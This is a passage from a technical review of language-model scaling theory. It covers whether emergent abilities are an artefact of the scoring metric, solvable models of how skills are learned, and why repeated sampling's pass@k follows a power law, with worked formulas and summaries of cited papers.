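The smallest model appears unable to do the task, although it gets half the steps right. If a task has K steps and a small error rate ε in each, the success rate is about e^(−Kε). Keeping the same success rate on a task with twice as many steps therefore requires half the error per step, which here means a model ten times larger.

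Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that abilities usually seem to emerge abruptly because of the metric used to score them. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens of the answer were wrong, instead of by whether the whole answer was right, its improvement with size became smooth. With larger test sets, even small models did better than chance on the original score. In a large collection of benchmarks, more than 92 percent of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. Schaeffer and his colleagues also produced apparent emergence in image networks by choosing a sufficiently harsh metric.

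One reply is that the harsh metric is often the one that matters. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and users care about when a model becomes reliable, even if it improved smoothly. Another reply comes from experiments. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted test scores against pretraining loss and found tasks on which models stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, even with continuous metrics. In the artificial dataset of Michaud and colleagues, the loss on each parity task also stayed flat and then dropped. That loss is cross-entropy, which is already continuous, so the choice of metric can't explain the drop.

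If scoring causes the abrupt jump, forecasting it is fairly easy. Researchers can measure the probability that small models get each step right, extrapolate to larger models, and multiply the probabilities for all the steps. This fails if the steps are not independent or if the probability of getting a single step right rises abruptly. Multiple-choice tests are harder to forecast because the score also depends on how much probability the model gives to the wrong options, which may not fall smoothly.

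### One skill behind a task

In the quantization model, an ability appears suddenly if it depends on a single quantum, or on a few that the network learns at about the same time.

If the frequency p of the skill is known, this account predicts how much data and how many parameters a network needs to learn it. The number of examples needed is proportional to 1/p. The skill's rank in the list grows as p^(−1/(1+α)), and so does the number of parameters needed to reach it. With α = 0.35, a skill that is ten times rarer takes ten times the data but only 5.5 times the parameters. For real abilities, however, researchers can't yet list the quanta that a task needs or count how often text uses them. The account therefore explains why an ability might appear suddenly, but researchers can't yet use it to predict at what scale that will happen.

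Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derived the shape of the transition. Each skill has its own feature, as in a linear model, but its strength R is the product of two trainable weights, a and b, as it would be in a network with two layers. The slope for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so both learn slowly while they are small. If they start equal and the target strength is 1, gradient descent gives

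dR/dt = 2p R(1 − R)

whose solution is an S-shaped curve. A model with a single weight per skill has dR/dt = p(1 − R) instead, and starts improving at once.

If R starts at 0.0001, it reaches one half at t = 4.6/p, and the rise from 10 to 90 percent takes only 2.2/p. Smaller starting weights delay the rise without changing how long it takes, so the transition looks sharper. A skill that is ten times rarer follows the same curve ten times more slowly. Adding up the curves of many skills with power-law frequencies gives a smooth loss, with the same exponents as the quantization model.

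Nam and colleagues fitted one parameter of their model to a real two-layer network. The model then correctly predicted when successive parity skills would appear as training time, data or network size increased, though the researchers knew every skill in the dataset and its frequency.

The formula also shows why it is hard to predict from the loss when a skill will appear. Halfway through the wait, at t = 2.3/p, R has grown a hundredfold to 0.01, but the squared error on the skill, (1 − R)², has fallen by only 2 percent. Measuring R directly would reveal the growth much earlier, but for a language model's ability, one would first have to know which internal quantity to measure.

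### Combinations of skills

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) consider abilities that combine several skills. They assume that each piece of text draws on a random set of skills, and that a model's excess loss appears as mistakes on questions about the text. They then use random-graph theory to bound how many skills and combinations of skills those mistakes can affect.

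To a rough approximation, a model that fails on a small fraction θ of skills fails on about kθ of the combinations of k skills. Halving θ therefore makes the model as good at combinations of 2k skills as it was at combinations of k. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, increasing both parameters and data tenfold cuts the reducible loss by slightly more than half. So each such increase should roughly double the number of skills that a model can combine at a given level of success.

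The model can't have learned most of these combinations from examples. With 10,000 skills there are about 4 × 10^14 sets of four, but Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens would make only 1.4 billion texts of a thousand tokens each. If the assumptions hold, the model becomes competent at combinations as its loss falls, without separate training.

In this theory, performance does not jump. The success rate on a long combination of skills rises steeply, for much the same reason as in the ten-step task. The theory adds an argument that the loss alone can determine how well a model combines skills it has never seen together. The theory can predict average performance over random combinations, but not a particular ability. Those averages would be misleading if real texts combine skills far from randomly, or if some combinations require a skill of their own.

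### Chance differences between runs

Researchers usually train one model of each size, so a jump in ability between two sizes can also be due to chance. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many small transformers from different random seeds on tasks such as adding numbers longer than those in the training data. At some sizes the runs fell into two groups, those that succeeded and those that failed. The share of successful runs changed gradually with size, but a series with one run per size could look smooth or abrupt depending on the seeds. The pattern persisted when they measured performance with continuous loss metrics.

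Suppose successful runs score 95 percent and failed ones 5 percent, and that a tenfold increase in size raises the chance of success from 20 to 80 percent. The average score rises from 23 to 77 percent, although neither average is close to what a run is likely to score. The median jumps from 5 to 95 percent.

This variation is larger in some cases than in others. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds per size. Training mostly followed the same course, with a few outlying runs. Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the loss on a given token dropped at about the same time from different random starts. Michaud and colleagues' parity results were noisier when scaling network size than when scaling data, which led them to suspect that the starting weights partly determine which skills a small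 network learns.

Random seeds probably matter most for abilities that a network can just barely learn, because a small difference can then determine which of two solutions it reaches. Near such a threshold, a forecast should be a probability of success, which researchers can estimate by training many small models. They can't check the forecast this way for the largest models, because developers rarely train the same one twice.

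## Why does repeated sampling also follow a power law?

A trained language model can solve more problems if it tries each one many times. It chooses tokens at random according to their probabilities, so its attempts differ, and one may succeed where the others fail. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) measured this effect with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. The paper defines coverage, also called pass@k, as the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. The failure rate is one minus the coverage.

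On a collection of mathematics problems called MATH, the coverage of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters rose from 0.27 percent with one attempt to 57 percent with 10,000. A DeepSeek model fixed 15.9 percent of a set of real software faults with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. The curves rose smoothly over as many as four factors of ten, and most of them roughly followed

ln(coverage) ≈ −c k^(−a)

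with a and c fitted to each curve. When failures are rare, −ln(coverage) is almost equal to the failure rate, which then falls as a power law in k. The fits are less exact than those for training, and one model's curve on formal proofs clearly deviated from the formula.

### One problem and many problems

This is puzzling because the failure rate on any single problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. When p = 0.1, this probability is 35 percent after 10 attempts and 0.003 percent after 100. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the exponential decline on individual problems in the data of Brown and colleagues, but the average over the same problems fell as a power law.

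The explanation is that p varies from problem to problem. After k attempts, a model has probably solved the problems with p well above 1/k and missed most of those with p well below it. The failure rate is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. If the density of problems near p = 0 is C p^(a−1), that share is proportional to k^(−a). More exactly, since (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp) for small p,

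failure rate ≈ ∫ C p^(a−1) e^(−kp) dp = C Γ(a) k^(−a)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Like the error of Hutter's memorising learner, this is a power law made of exponentials. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions: the average can follow a power law only if the density near zero does.

Suppose p follows the distribution Beta(0.3, 1), whose density is 0.3 p^(−0.7). A single attempt succeeds 23 percent of the time on average, and the failure rate after k attempts is close to 0.90 k^(−0.3). This is about 0.23 after 100 attempts and 0.06 after 10,000, so halving the failure rate takes ten times as many attempts. If every problem had p = 0.23, the failure rate after 100 attempts would be about four in a trillion.

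Levi (2024) reached the same law a few months earlier in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, starting from Hutter's model. Levi's network has memorised every answer but sometimes fails to retrieve it, and its failure probabilities follow a Beta distribution. The formula also includes a ceiling on coverage. Fitting it to Brown and colleagues' curves gave exponents of about 0.35.

Levi also tried a model in which all problems are equally hard but attempts are correlated, so that k attempts are equivalent to fewer than k independent ones. For large k it fitted about as well, so we cannot tell the two explanations apart from the average curve alone. The curves for individual problems are exponential, which favours varying difficulty. Varying difficulty also makes attempts look correlated to anyone who doesn't know p, because every failure is evidence that the problem is hard. If p follows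 a Beta(0.3, 1) distribution, the first attempt succeeds 23 percent of the time, but an attempt that follows 100 failures succeeds only 0.3 percent of the time.

### How well does the distribution of p predict the curve?

Schaeffer and colleagues estimated p for 128 MATH problems and seven Pythia models, fitted a smooth distribution to the estimates, and derived the exponent from it. The derived exponents closely matched those fitted directly to the coverage curves. Some agreement is guaranteed, because the values of p determine the curve and both estimates used the same attempts, so the comparison mainly tests whether a simple distribution describes the hard problems well enough.

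The directly fitted exponents rose from 0.19 for the model with 70 million parameters to 0.37 for the one with 12 billion. Part of this increase may come from the models' different single-attempt coverages rather than from a thinner tail of hard problems in larger models. The theorem describes the part of the curve where failures are rare, but according to the fit, the smallest model still fails on about 74 percent of problems after 10,000 attempts. At the start of the curve, coverage is k times the average p, and the apparent exponent is 1/(−ln coverage) regardless of the tail's shape. The fitted single-attempt coverages of 0.03 percent for the smaller model and 1.6 percent for the larger one give apparent exponents of 0.12 and 0.24.

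Brown and colleagues' plots of coverage against the logarithm of k support this reading. The curves for models of one family had nearly the same shape and differed mainly by a sideways shift, as they would if a better model multiplied every small p by the same factor, which would leave the tail exponent unchanged.

The power law fails if there are too few hard problems. If no problem has p below some minimum, the failure rate eventually falls exponentially. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) covers an intermediate case. If the density of p near zero shrinks as fast as e^(−1/p), the failure rate falls faster than any power of k but more slowly than an exponential. Every real benchmark has a hardest problem, so its power law must end. With M problems, the smallest p is typically about M^(−1/a), and the law can last for about M^(1/a) attempts. For 128 problems, that is about ten million attempts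 if a = 0.3, but only 128 if a = 1.

The curve levels off if some problems have p = 0. The Pythia models solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts at each one. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters failed on only one of 128 grade-school problems, and the answer key for that problem was wrong.

The theorem doesn't explain why the distribution of p should follow a power law near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers deliberately include a wide range of difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to results that form a power law. Problems with several steps could also produce one. If each step succeeds half the time, an extra step halves p. If each extra step also makes problems 20 percent rarer, then a = ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.32. This example is only an illustration, and it combines two exponentials in the same way as Miller's typing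 monkey.

### Forecasting from a few attempts

Developers want to predict coverage at 10,000 attempts without running that many. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) found that fitting a straight line to coverage at small k on logarithmic axes and extending it often predicts coverage above 100 percent. The fitted points all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and the slope may change as k grows.

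Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit the distribution of p and calculate the curve from it. With n attempts per problem, a p far below 1/n is too small to measure, but the number of problems with no successes shows how many problems have a p that small. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method's relative error was about a tenth of the straight line's. But on real data, Kazdan and colleagues found that it consistently underestimated coverage at large k. They fit a Beta distribution directly to the number of successes on each problem, and give the next attempt to whichever problem has the fewest successes so far. Their forecasts came closest to the coverage measured with 10,000 attempts per problem.

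*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) shows that such forecasts have to assume something about the distribution of p, because a limited number of attempts per problem can't fully determine it. A problem with p = 1/1,000 and one with p = 1/100,000 will both usually show no success in 16 attempts, but after 1,000 attempts the model will probably have solved the first and not the second. Only more attempts per problem can separate them; testing more problems doesn't help. The paper constructs two distributions of p that give identical results for up to 64 attempts per problem. Beyond that, one leads to a power law and the other eventually to an exponential.

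They also calculated how much this matters for four sets of results from Brown and colleagues. With 16 attempts per problem, the highest failure rate at k = 1,000 consistent with the results was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the set. With 64 attempts, the range for MATH shrank to about 3 percent. Assuming a Beta distribution narrows the range, but that assumption can be badly wrong. On the grade-school problems, nearly all the remaining failure came from one problem with 13 successes in 10,000 attempts, while every other problem had a p above 0.2. The Beta forecast of the failure rate was too low by a factor of at least 85.

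### Recognising the right answer

Solving a problem once in 10,000 attempts is useful only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. A proof checker can do this for formal proofs, and tests can often do it for programs. For ordinary mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues tried choosing the most common answer and using a reward model, a second network that scores answers. As the number of attempts increased from 100 to 10,000, the coverage of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH rose from 82.9 to 98.44 percent, but the share of problems where the best of these methods chose the right answer rose only from 40.50 to 41.41 percent.

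Voting stops improving because more attempts only make the most common answer more certain to win. If the right answer has a probability of 1 percent and some wrong answer has a probability of 5 percent, adding attempts makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

An imperfect checker also sets a limit. Suppose it accepts every right answer and a fraction f of wrong ones. An accepted answer is then right with probability

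p/(p + (1 − p)f)

which does not depend on k. For p = 1/10,000 and f = 1/1,000, it is 9 percent. If p follows Beta(0.3, 1), the final answer will be wrong on about 15 percent of problems, however many attempts the model makes. Tests can also reject good work. Of 122 programming problems that Brown and colleagues checked, 35 had supposedly correct reference solutions that failed the tests.

When answers can be nearly right, the error follows a different law. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a model that proposes k random numbers, from which a judge picks one. An ideal judge picks the number closest to the target, which is typically about 1/k away, so the squared error falls as k^(−2). If proposals become rarer near the target, with a density proportional to distance^β, the squared error falls as k^(−2/(1+β)). This power law holds even for a single problem, so it doesn't require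 problems to vary in difficulty.

### Dividing compute between training and sampling

A smaller model can make more attempts with the same compute. Brown and colleagues found that, at equal compute, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model always had higher coverage on MATH than the 70-billion-parameter one, but the larger model was almost always better on competitive programming.

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds a power-law term in k, the number of samples, to the Chinchilla law and uses the Beta distribution to justify it. When the compute budget covers both training and sampling, the best choice is a smaller model trained on more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends. A separate term for k assumes that sampling helps models of every size in the same way. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) instead allows the gain from sampling to depend on training.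 In its solvable linear model, target noise varies across test cases, and the failure rate falls as a pure power of k only once the trained predictor has no systematic error left.

### Longer reasoning

Repeated sampling leaves p fixed, but reasoning models can change it by using inference compute to write out many intermediate steps before they answer. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) reports results from 128 responses to each of 30 competition problems. Several problems that the model rarely solved with short reasoning became reliably solvable when it could use up to 128,000 tokens, but others did not.

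Measured accuracy changes less regularly with reasoning length than with the number of samples. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes accuracy that rises with length, peaks and then declines. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) found that returns diminished and that models abandoned correct answers as they continued reasoning. The benefit also depends on the task. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens on factual questions with almost no change in accuracy. Some of the apparent decline may be a selection effect, since models tend to write more when a problem is hard for them.

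Most theories explain the peak as a balance between two errors. In a simple version, dividing a problem into T steps leaves a risk of c/T that some step is still too hard, and each step adds a risk ε of a mistake. The total, c/T + εT, is lowest at T = √(c/ε). With c = 4 and ε = 0.0001, the best length is 200 steps, where the failure rate is about 4 percent. At 1,000 steps, the failure rate is about 10 percent. A more capable model has a smaller c and so a shorter best length. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) also concludes that the best length shrinks as models improve. It derives the optimum from general scaling laws, without assuming a particular relation between error and difficulty. In its tests, however, the hardest competition problems showed no clear best length.

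*Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a theorem that the error must fall and then rise with the number of reasoning steps. The rise depends on an extra error term that grows as reasoning continues. Without that term, and with steps of equal size, the formula gives an error that falls steadily towards a floor, so the theorem largely assumes the decline in accuracy it is meant to explain.

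*An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) does find a power law, in a model that refines its answer by applying one learned operation repeatedly. If the training tasks were not varied enough, the operation contains a systematic error that repetition eventually amplifies, so there is a best number of repetitions, t*. As the variety of tasks approaches a threshold, t* grows without limit, while the error at t* falls only as (t*)^(−1/2). This relation compares differently trained models, each at its own t*, and does not describe how one model's error falls as it reasons longer.

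These theories explain why an optimum might exist, but finding one in a measured curve does not identify its cause, because any combination of a falling error and a rising one produces an optimum. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), for example, attributes the decline to the limited capacity of attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to draw information from earlier tokens, rather than to the difficulty of the individual steps. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to vary the length of the reasoning and the difficulty of its steps separately.
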